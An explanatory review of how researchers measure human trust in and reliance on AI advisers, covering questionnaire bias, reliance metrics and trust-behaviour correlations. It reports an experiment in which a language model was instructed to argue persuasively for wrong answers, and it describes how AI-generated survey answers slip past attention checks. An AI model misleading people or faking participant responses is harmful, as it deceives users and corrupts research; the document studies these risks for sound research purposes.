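A more demanding test is to change different grounds for trust separately. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* varied both how trustworthy an agent was and whether people had cognitive reasons to trust it, such as competence, or emotional ones. Factor analysis separated cognitive trust from affective trust, but both scores responded to both changes, so a change meant to affect one kind of trust can also affect the other.

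### Comparing groups of people

Groups that trust a system equally can still answer a questionnaire differently. Suppose users in two countries have the same trust in an aid, but "has integrity" sounds like higher praise in one country's language, so users there rate the aid half a point lower on that statement. This lowers their average score on a ten-statement questionnaire by 0.05 points. If five statements have the same problem, the gap is 0.25 points, and a researcher may mistake it for a difference in trust.

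Researchers look for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which means checking whether the same factor model works in each group. They do this in steps, and each step allows more comparisons:

1. If the statements form the same factors in every group, the questionnaire has the same general structure.
2. If the loadings are also equal, researchers can compare how trust is related to other things, such as frequency of use.
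3. If people with equal trust also give the same average answer to each statement, researchers can compare average trust scores.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* reports that its questionnaire passed all these steps for gender. Across nationalities, the factors and loadings matched, but people with equal trust answered some statements differently. The researchers therefore let the model estimate the average answers to those statements separately for each nationality. Comparisons of raw averages between countries lack this correction. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), which used the Human-Computer Trust Scale in two international samples of 711 and 227 people, also reports only partial invariance across countries. Its analysis mostly concerns relationships between variables, which partial invariance affects less than it affects comparisons of averages.

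The same problem can arise when one group answers at different times. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found that trust had three dimensions after people used an automated product, matching Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Before use, performance and process formed a single dimension. People who have never used a product may have no basis for judging how it works separately from how well it works.

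The final before-use and after-use versions also contain different numbers of statements (14 and 11), which may account for some of the difference. But if experience changes what the answers measure, subtracting the before-use rating from the after-use rating does not simply measure how much trust has grown. To measure that change, researchers should use the same statements both times and check that they form the same factors.

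## Influences that move ratings without a change in trust

A valid questionnaire can still give misleading scores, because things other than the system's behavior also affect ratings. Some influences, such as question order, change people's answers but not their trust. Others, such as calling a system "AI", may change how people feel about it, but a researcher would still be wrong to attribute that change to the system's design. An influence that raises all ratings equally usually cancels out when a researcher compares two systems, but one that raises the ratings of only one system looks just like a difference in trust.

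### The order and wording of questions

*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* found that ratings on the Jian scale skew upwards. It also counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so many published averages may be too high.

Overall scores may be high partly because few people would call an ordinary tool deceptive or underhanded. Someone who answers 1 to the five distrust statements, which becomes 7 after reversal, and a neutral 4 to the seven trust statements gets an overall score of (5 × 7 + 7 × 4)/12, or 5.25. Reporting trust and distrust separately avoids this inflation, because the trust score is then 4.

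The order of the statements may matter too. In *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, Gehlbach and Barge found in three experiments that people sometimes use their answer to one question as a starting point for the next and adjust it too little. Neighbouring answers then become more alike, which can make a questionnaire seem more reliable than it is. On the Jian scale, a user who has just given a rating of 1 to five distrust statements may then give lower trust ratings than they otherwise would. A researcher can check this by giving half the participants the trust statements first. Gehlbach and Barge recommend mixing in questions about related subjects, so a trust study could alternate trust statements with questions about ease of use.

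Evidence is mixed on whether the order of the answer options affects ratings. Boise State University's *Design Surveys Using Evidence-Based Principles* says people agree more when "strongly agree" comes first, partly because they see the positive answers first. But *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found that order had little or no effect when 1,198 students completed a personality questionnaire.

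### Constant shifts and ceilings

Suppose five people use version A of a skin-cancer aid and five others use version B. They all rate "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7. The table shows their ratings with neutral wording, then with wording that makes everyone want to answer one, two or three points higher.

| Upward shift | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Average for A | Average for B | Difference |
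|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 point | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 points | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 points | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

If the question's wording raises every rating by one point, the difference between the versions stays the same. The shift would mislead only someone who took the average of 6.2 as proof of high trust, or compared it with an average from a study with neutral wording. With a two-point shift, two users of version A would have answered 8, but the scale stops at 7, so the difference shrinks to 0.6. With a three-point shift, it almost disappears, although people still trust version A more.

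When a scale has such a ceiling, many people choose the highest answer. A researcher can check for this in a small trial and, if necessary, add statements that are harder to agree with, such as "I trust the system completely".

Despite its positive bias, the Jian scale can still detect large differences, such as those in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. But two good systems could both score so near the top that their ratings would barely differ.

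### What the system is called

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 622 people a short description of a decision at work. In one version, a system judged a call-centre employee from recordings of calls. In the other, it assigned a factory worker to check part of a machine. The researchers changed only what they called the system, or replaced it with a human manager, and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system or manager to do the task well. Each average below comes from 40 to 48 people.

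| Name | Judging an employee | Assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

Of the six names for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest trust ratings for judging an employee and the lowest for assigning work. A researcher therefore can't correct for a name's effect by adding or subtracting the same amount for every task.

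A name that makes a system sound capable does not necessarily make people trust it. In another study by Langer and colleagues, 397 people rated their impressions of different names for a system, with no particular task specified. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 out of 5 for competence, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44.

The choice of name can also determine whether a study replicates an earlier result. Langer and colleagues took their descriptions from an experiment that had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. They found the same when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word used in the original experiment, so the wording can't be the only reason the results differed.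 With fewer than 50 people per group, some comparisons could easily reach significance by chance.

Other studies have found that mentioning AI lowers ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read identical medical advice, and those who thought AI had helped produce it rated it less reliable and less empathetic. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that the term lowered emotional trust in products such as televisions. But people may not act on these opinions. In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) found that labels changed what people said about algorithms but not how much they followed the algorithms' advice.

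The simplest remedy is to use the same neutral name for every system in a study. If the real product is sold as "AI", the researcher can show all participants identical output but give some of them that name and others the neutral one. Any difference between the two groups' average ratings that is larger than chance would explain then comes from the name.

### Expecting the system to help

A placebo is a sham medical treatment that can make patients feel better because they expect it to work. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect in people solving word puzzles online. They told some participants that a system would adapt the difficulty to their errors, and others that an AI would use a webcam to adapt it to their heart rate and facial expressions, although no system actually adapted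 the puzzles.

In the first experiment, people who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than those who were told they would get no help, and afterwards rated their performance higher. The story about a webcam system had no significant effect. In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system and thought they had done better with it. The number of errors did not differ significantly in either experiment.

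High expectations do not always carry over into later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets in three rounds with the same ordinary mouse. They presented it once as a normal mouse, once as one with predictive AI, and once as one that used AI to respond to signals from a sensor under the student's other hand.

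| Supposed mouse | Expected performance (1–7) | Usability after use (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.61 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 82.7 |
| AI with sensor | 5.64 | 73.3 |

The differences in expectations were statistically significant. The usability ratings gave no clear evidence of an effect, and students were about equally fast and accurate each time. In interviews, though, some students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed small ones. If the third mouse's lower usability score was not due to chance, it may reflect the nuisance of keeping a hand on the sensor.

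The questions in both studies were about performance or usability, not trust. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment closer to trust, in which 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes. The researchers told each person that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives, or would try to deceive them. The description was believed by 88% of the first group, 79% of the second and 44% of the third. Those who heard that the chatbot cared rated its advice higher.

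But these people did not all rate the same conversation. Those who believed the chatbot cared wrote more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. To measure the effect of the description alone, a researcher could show everyone the same recorded conversation.

People may keep their high expectations of a system even after being warned that it is bad. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told some participants that an AI system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. These participants still expected to do better with the system than without it. Among the 64 participants, scores on the Jian scale did not differ between those who had heard a positive description of the system and those who had heard a negative one. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

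A better remedy is to compare the real system with a sham one that has the same description. Suppose users rate an ordinary system 4.8, a sham AI 5.3 and a real AI 5.6. A researcher who left out the sham would report that the AI raised ratings by 0.8 points, when only 0.3 came from what it did. Asking users about their expectations before use also helps, because any difference in ratings at that point can't come from using the system.

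### Familiar recommendations

Users of a film recommender tend to prefer lists of films they already know. In *Item familiarity as a possible confounding factor in user-centric recommender systems evaluation*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015) asked people to rate at least 15 films and then gave them ten recommendations from one of five algorithms. One algorithm didn't use their ratings and listed the most popular films, and the people who received its list reported the closest match to their tastes.

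Across the 96 people in the analysis, the share of recommended films they knew correlated with how well the list seemed to match their tastes (0.68), willingness to recommend the system to a friend (0.55), and willingness to use it again (0.40). These are measures of satisfaction, not trust, and Jannach and colleagues note that the correlations don't prove that familiarity caused the satisfaction. One possible explanation is effort, since people took an average of 75 seconds to rate the ten popular films but 316 seconds to rate the films from the algorithm that recommended the most obscure ones.

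Familiarity with the recommended items could distort a comparison of trust between recommenders. Suppose people rate their trust in each film recommendation, and their ratings average 4.2 for films they know and 3.4 for films they don't, whichever recommender suggested them. If they know 80% of the films from recommender A and 30% of those from B, A's average is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.4, or 4.04, and B's is 3.64. Recommender A seems more trusted, but the gap disappears when the researcher compares ratings of known and unknown films separately.

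To make this comparison, the researcher has to ask people which films they know. But familiarity does not always distort ratings, because someone who sees several favourite films on a list has some evidence that the recommender can predict their taste, and may reasonably trust it more.

### Taking credit and giving blame

Penn State's *Subtle signals can influence whether people trust online recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment in which 226 people received either good or bad film recommendations. The researchers told participants that the recommendations were based on people with similar tastes (collaborative filtering), their own past choices (content-based filtering), or details such as their age and gender (demographic filtering). Only this explanation differed between the three groups.

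People trusted the supposed collaborative system most, even when its recommendations were bad. With the collaborative and content-based systems, they typically credited themselves for good films and blamed the system for bad ones. They did this less with the demographic system, perhaps because giving their age and gender felt like a smaller contribution than describing their tastes.

Users' habit of taking credit for good results and blaming the system for bad ones could make trust ratings fall more after bad recommendations than they rise after equally good ones. It could also distort a comparison between a recommender that asks for 50 film ratings and one that asks for none, since users of the first have more reason to take credit for its successes. To check for this bias, researchers can ask users how far they and the system were each responsible for the result. Asking for the same amount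 of input in every condition removes one source of the problem. But uneven falls and rises don't prove this bias, because users may learn more about a system from a bad recommendation than from a good one.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may give the ratings they think the researcher hopes for. Kosch and colleagues described all three kinds of support to everyone before asking whether they would do better than the other groups. In the mouse study, students also compared how well they expected to perform with different mice. Participants could easily have guessed that the researchers wanted to know whether AI helped, and a polite participant might have rated the AI highly without expecting much from it.

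von Felten and colleagues asked the students afterwards whether they had suspected deception, and none had. This shows that the cover story worked, but it does not rule out politeness. A student who believed that the mouse contained AI could still have guessed that the researchers wanted it to succeed.

In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, participants who heard that the AI made people perform worse did not expect to do worse with it. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that people just repeat what the researcher tells them. Participants may still have assumed that researchers who build an AI want good ratings for it.

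Participants are less likely to guess a study's purpose if each sees only one system and the introduction is neutral. Someone other than the system's developer should collect the ratings. At the end, the researcher can ask participants what they thought the study was about. If only those who guessed correctly rated the AI higher, their guesses probably explain the result better than trust does. To estimate how much such guesses could affect ratings, the researcher can openly tell one group that high ratings are expected and another that low ratings are expected, then compare the two groups' ratings.

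### Careless answers

Paid participants in online studies sometimes answer without reading the questions, and the share that researchers exclude varies. Langer and colleagues excluded 100 of 722 people from a study of trust, 76 because they did not choose an answer they were instructed to choose and 24 because they could not recall what the system was called. In the first puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues, 75 people, about a fifth of the participants, failed questions about the instructions.

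Jannach and colleagues used more checks, and only 96 of their 175 participants completed the survey successfully. About one in five of the films that participants could rate did not exist, so anyone who rated one had not been paying attention. The researchers also removed people who took less than a second per rating, ignored an instruction to choose a specific answer, or answered inconsistently when a question reappeared with its answer options reversed.

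Random answers pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale and shrink the differences between systems. Suppose attentive users rate two systems 5.5 and 4.5 on average, but 20% of participants answer at random and average 4 for both. The first system's average becomes 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.2 and the second's becomes 4.4, so the difference shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8.

Someone who carelessly answers 7 to every statement on the Jian scale gets a fairly neutral overall score of 4.5, so the researcher has to check the individual answers.

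Checks can also exclude people who resemble real users. Asking participants to recall the system's name removes those who never noticed it, but many real users may not notice it either. A study of names could then exaggerate their effect on ordinary users, though excluding 24 of 722 people would not change the averages much. Researchers should choose their checks before they see the results and report how many people failed in each condition. If more people fail after using a bad system, perhaps because it bored them, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

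### Answers from AI systems

A participant can also have an AI system complete the survey. De Duro and colleagues openly used GPT-4 to simulate answers to their trust questionnaire before giving it to people, and someone paid per survey could do the same in secret.

Most of the checks described above catch people who don't read the questions, but a language model processes every question. It can select a specific answer when instructed to, repeat the system's name and answer a reversed question consistently. A program can also wait a few seconds before each answer to avoid seeming too fast. Invented film titles might catch a model that rates everything on a list, but not one that skips titles it doesn't recognise.

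Answers from a language model would probably harm a study in a different way from careless ones, because they would tend to be coherent and could produce a high Cronbach's alpha. A model that reads about an assistant giving bad advice would probably give it low trust ratings, as most people would. The questionnaire would then seem to work well, even though some of the answers did not measure any person's trust.

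AI-generated answers are a particular risk in studies where participants only read a description and answer questions. Requiring participants to use the system makes cheating harder, but a usage log does not prove that a person used it, since AI agents can also operate software. Researchers who suspect this problem can have some participants complete the study in a supervised room and compare their ratings with the online ones. If the two groups are otherwise similar but the online ratings vary much less or differ much more between conditions, AI-generated answers are one possible explanation.

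## Comparing trust ratings with what people do

Trust does not determine reliance, so researchers studying how closely the two are related must record behaviour as well as ratings. They must also decide which behaviour counts as reliance and know when following the system was a mistake.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's advice. It includes matches that would have happened without the advice. Suppose a skin-cancer aid classifies 70% of moles correctly, a user working alone classifies 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on about 42% of moles and wrong on about 12%, so a user who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about 54% of the time.

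Many researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected two answers this way. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it, whereas many real users read the advice before forming an opinion.

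When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

If a user values a used car at £6,000, an assistant suggests £10,000 and the user settles on £9,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a user who moves only from £9,900 to £10,200 gets a weight of 3. Researchers have to decide in advance how to treat such cases. The formula in the appendix by Raees and Papangelis is upside down and would give 1.33 instead of 0.75 in the first example.

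For a system that raises alarms, one overall figure can hide a difference between how people respond to an alarm and how they respond when there is none. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calculates the two separately. Compliance is the share of the aid's alarms after which the screener rejects the bag. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is the share of bags without an alarm that the screener passes. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites evidence that false alarms reduce compliance and missed targets reduce reliance in this narrower sense. A screener might ignore most alarms but pass every bag without one, and a single trust rating would have to cover both behaviors.

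Automated driving systems give drivers little advice to accept or reject. *How Can I Trust You?* instead treats drivers as relying on the automation when they keep it switched on and monitor the driving less.

### When following advice is a mistake

None of these measures shows whether people followed the right advice. In this invented example, a user classifies ten moles as harmless or suspicious, sees the aid's advice on each, and gives a final answer.

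| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

The user followed nine of the ten pieces of advice, including all three that were wrong. The agreement fraction is 90%, and the user switched to the aid's answer in four of the five disagreements, or 80%. But only six final answers are right, the same number as the user's first answers and one fewer than the aid's seven. A second user who relied on the aid less but appropriately, following the seven correct pieces of advice and rejecting the three wrong ones, would get every mole right with an agreement fraction of only 70%.

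Raees and Papangelis found three ways of scoring this difference. Ten of the 22 studies use what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. The first user over-relied on all three wrong pieces of advice and under-relied on one of the seven right ones.

Another ten studies use the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It excludes cases in which the user and the aid agreed from the start, because the user then had no conflicting advice to judge. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here in two of three cases. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, here in neither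 of two cases. These scores suggest that the user's problem is failing to resist bad advice, although two moles are far too few to be sure.

The remaining two studies use the dominance view, in which researchers assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In the example, the advice corrected two answers and made two others wrong.

The same name can refer to different calculations. The appendix to the review defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By this definition, the first user's over-reliance is 2/5, or 40%, instead of three out of three. Readers should check the formula before comparing rates from different studies.

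All these scores also require a correct answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous. A viewer's decision to watch a recommended film has no correct answer, and much of what chatbots write has no single correct version. In such cases researchers can measure reliance, but they need another standard to judge whether it was appropriate.

People who trust a system more may accept more of its advice, both good and bad. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, found that doctors with higher trust had higher relative AI reliance (accepting good advice) but lower relative self-reliance (rejecting bad advice). The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these two scores, but its test statistics give only 5.9% and 4.4%. For the first score, F is 13.9 with 222 degrees of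 freedom, and 13.9/(13.9 + 222) is 5.9%. The printed percentages are apparently the correlations, about 0.24 and −0.21. Trust ratings therefore only weakly predicted whether a doctor would accept advice, and they did not show whether the doctor would tell good advice from bad.

### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with behaviour in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

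In the first four conversations, which established its record, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer, so their main result is the fraction of participants who switched, based on one decision each.

The experiments differed in several ways:

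- Experiment 1 had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation.
- Experiment 2 had 128 students, who received no such feedback. In both of these experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had been unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%.
- Experiment 3 had 420 students and gave feedback to a random half or so of them. The fifth question was the one that each student had most confidently answered correctly (95% confidence on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.
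- Experiment 4 had 263 adults making decisions, all with feedback. Their adviser was either a language model or another participant.

The table shows how often people followed the adviser in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
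| 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the fairest test of feedback because feedback was assigned at random. With feedback, people followed the assistant that had always been right far more than the one that had always been wrong. Without it, they followed the one that had always been wrong slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants saw only a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation. They followed the AI less, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, they followed 25% of hints from an AI with a good record and 6% from one with a bad record, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

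People without feedback rejected many false claims at the time. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But they did not carry their doubts over to the fifth conversation. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

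Reliance that matches a system's record can still go wrong. In Experiment 3, students had good reason to believe the assistant because it had answered four out of four questions correctly. It then persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct answer. Their reliance was sensible given that record, but it would count as an error under every measure of appropriate reliance described above.

After the fifth conversation, participants rated the adviser on several scales from 1 to 7. For the rating that Jones and colleagues call "reliable", participants said how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. In Lee and See's sequence from beliefs to behaviour, this is an intention. Participants also rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, which is a belief. The averages below are in the order always right, half right and never right.

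| Experiment | Would follow in a real situation | How often incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 4.1, 3.9, 2.5 | 3.0, 4.6, 5.6 |
| 2, no feedback | 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| 4, feedback, AI adviser | 5.4, 4.0, – | 2.4, 4.0, – |
| 4, feedback, human adviser | 4.3, 3.8, – | 2.8, 4.0, – |

The students in Experiment 1 rated the reliability of the assistant that had never been right at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had followed its advice on the fifth question. Three things partly explain this difference. The students were so unsure about the fifth question that about 40% would have switched by chance, according to the researchers' baseline. They had no money at stake, while the rating asked about a real situation. They also gave the rating after learning the answer to the fifth question, so they had more evidence than when they made their decision. Still, 61% is significantly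 above the chance level. An adviser that always picks the wrong one of two answers is as informative as one that is always right, so students who had noticed the pattern should have chosen the opposite answer.

In Experiment 2, when students got no feedback, the assistant's accuracy affected their ratings of it but not their reliance on it. They judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors, by a full point on the scale. Their intention to follow it was 0.6 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant, and their actual reliance differed by one percentage point.

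This pattern should be read with some caution because it appeared in different ratings in different experiments. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the assistant that was never right as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not differ reliably. In Experiment 4, people's estimates of a human adviser's errors matched the adviser's record, but neither their intention to follow the adviser nor their behaviour differed significantly. Each experiment also had six ratings, so a few might reach significance by chance.

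Participants could not tell deliberate falsehood from honest error. In Experiment 1, they rated the likelihood that the assistant that was never right had made mistakes at 5.7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. The consent form had mentioned that the study involved some deception, so people without that warning might be less suspicious of a chatbot that tries to steer them.

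The last experiment suggests that reliance on AI starts high. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, people switched to the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements and to a human adviser's in 50%. A good record then helped the AI more than the human advisers, possibly because many of them explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

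All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from psychology students in single sessions. People who use an assistant for months may find other ways to judge it, such as comparing its answers with a colleague's.

### How strongly ratings and reliance correlate

In Experiment 1, the groups that gave higher reliability ratings also followed the assistant more. Across the three groups, the correlation between the average rating and the percentage who followed the assistant is 0.94. But only correlations across individuals can show whether, among people with the same assistant, those who gave higher ratings followed it more.

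Patton collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation or agreement with it. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. At that average, differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Eight correlations were negative; in those cases, people who reported more trust tended to rely slightly less on the automation.

The average is rough, partly because many of the correlations come from the same people, including four from one group of 98. The highest, 0.71, comes from six participants in Muir and Moray's pasteuriser experiments, which also supplied a correlation of −0.16. One study reported a correlation only where it was significant, which may have raised the average. Trust was more closely related to monitoring. The average correlation in three studies was −0.31, so people who trusted automation more tended to look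 at it less.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the correlation between trust and reliance across people as quite low. Looking at experiments that changed how reliable the automation was, they found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when the automation improved. The exact ratio depends on how one scales ratings and behaviour to compare them, but ratings also responded to quality more than behaviour did in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues.

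Results for conversational AI are similar. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an assistant discussed an expert's proposal with users. Trust in the assistant's competence had a standardised effect of 0.21 on reliance. In each condition, between 38% and 44% of people switched from approving the proposal to rejecting it. The study found no evidence that a warmer or more personalised assistant affected reliance through trust.

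People can also rate one adviser as more trustworthy than another without behaving differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the person, by 0.92 standard deviations, but average donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

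However, when advisers suggested an amount, the chatbots' suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Someone who followed a chatbot completely would have donated about the same as someone who followed a person, so the donations can't show which adviser people relied on more. To find out, the researchers would have to make the two advisers' suggestions clearly different or calculate weight of advice for each participant who received a suggestion.

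### What random error does to the correlation

Some of the gap between trust and reliance comes from imprecise measurement. Measures of reliance contain random error, just as trust ratings do. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, they add to the variance of both measures but not to the covariance between them. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the errors make it smaller:

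observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour).

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.60, the trust score has a reliability of 0.92 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √(0.92 × 0.50), or 0.41. Trust will appear to explain 17% of the variance in reliance when it really explains 36%.

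A reliability of 0.92, roughly that of repeated film ratings, is optimistic for trust. A reliability of 0.50 for behaviour is plausible when each person makes only a few decisions, because whether someone follows one piece of advice depends on the question, their first answer and luck. If a single decision has a reliability of 0.10, the total over nine decisions has a reliability of 0.50, and the total over 36 has a reliability of 0.80. With one decision per person, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.18.

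Measurement error may explain part of the low average of 0.15, but probably not all of it. Patton averaged the published correlations without correcting for this error. Dividing 0.15 by √(0.92 × 0.50) gives a corrected value of 0.22, or about 5% of the variance. For the true correlation to be 0.60, behaviour would need a reliability of only 0.07, which is implausible for studies in which people made dozens of decisions. The correction depends on accurate reliabilities, and researchers seldom report one for reliance.

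Other features of a study can raise the correlation. If people rate their trust after deciding, they may infer it from what they did. A user who has followed an aid all afternoon might reason that they must trust it. Including both a good and a bad system also raises the overall correlation, even if ratings do not predict behavior among users of the same system.

### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. A rating that accounts for 2% or 5% of the variation is little help in predicting whether doctors will follow a diagnostic aid. The question about following advice in a real situation is especially hard for defenders of ratings to explain. It is directly about behaviour, yet in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's answers about the assistant that was never right did not match what most of them had just done.

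The other reading is that trust ratings measure an attitude, which should differ from reliance because other things, such as self-confidence, also affect what people do. In Patton's experiments, which used a simulated warehouse and a ship-identification task, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Two users who both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 may therefore behave quite differently if one rates their own skill at 6 and the other at 3. In a group of users who all rate their trust at 5, trust alone would predict nothing about who uses the automation more, even though each of them weighed it against their self-confidence.

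The experiments with the never-right assistant showed a similar pattern. Students who received feedback followed the assistant 61% of the time when they were unsure about a question and 21% of the time when they felt sure, although its record was equally bad in both cases.

Workload can also cause trust ratings and behaviour to diverge. In a study by Karpinsky and colleagues that Patton reviews, people with more to do looked at the automated task less and gave lower trust ratings. Researchers usually interpret looking less as a sign of trust, but these people may have looked less because they had no attention to spare.

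Convenience and embarrassment also affect how much people rely on a system. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to study how students choose between AI and human experts. Students doubted the AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because social barriers made them reluctant to ask a human.

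Risk changes what people will let a system do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. People rejected all three in 12% of choices about which one to consult and in 38% of choices about which one could act on their behalf, though the advisers were the same in both cases. The choices were hypothetical, so they show changes in willingness to rely on an adviser, not in actual reliance.

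The second reading is a more convincing account of what people do, but it lets a researcher blame workload, risk or confidence afterwards whenever ratings fail to predict reliance. To avoid this, the researcher should predict beforehand when the correlation will be high. Hoff and Bashir, whom Patton cites, suggest that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation helps them or have little freedom to choose. Trust ratings should therefore predict reliance best among people who have seen the system's results and can easily do without it.

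A fair test would also match each trust rating to the decision it is meant to predict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares the trust that people report at the end of one problem with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next, so the rating comes before the behaviour and the task stays the same. A researcher could add ratings of self-confidence and workload, and collect enough decisions to estimate how reliably they measure reliance. If trust then predicts switching among people with similar confidence and workload, the low correlations in earlier studies were partly due to what those studies left out. If trust still barely predicts switching, people's reports of trust have little to do with how they use the system.

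## Testing whether users notice manipulated recommendations

Trust ratings could warn of manipulation if they fell when a film site began to favour, say, a studio that had paid it. A researcher can test this by altering the recommendations for a randomly chosen group of users, leaving them alone for a control group, and comparing what the two groups report. Users may detect the change at any of three levels:

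- They rate the system lower than the control group does.
- They say that the system steered them.
- They identify what it promoted.

In an invented example, a site raises its predictions for one studio's films by a star for half of its users.

| | Control group | Altered group |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to "I can trust the system" (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.8 |
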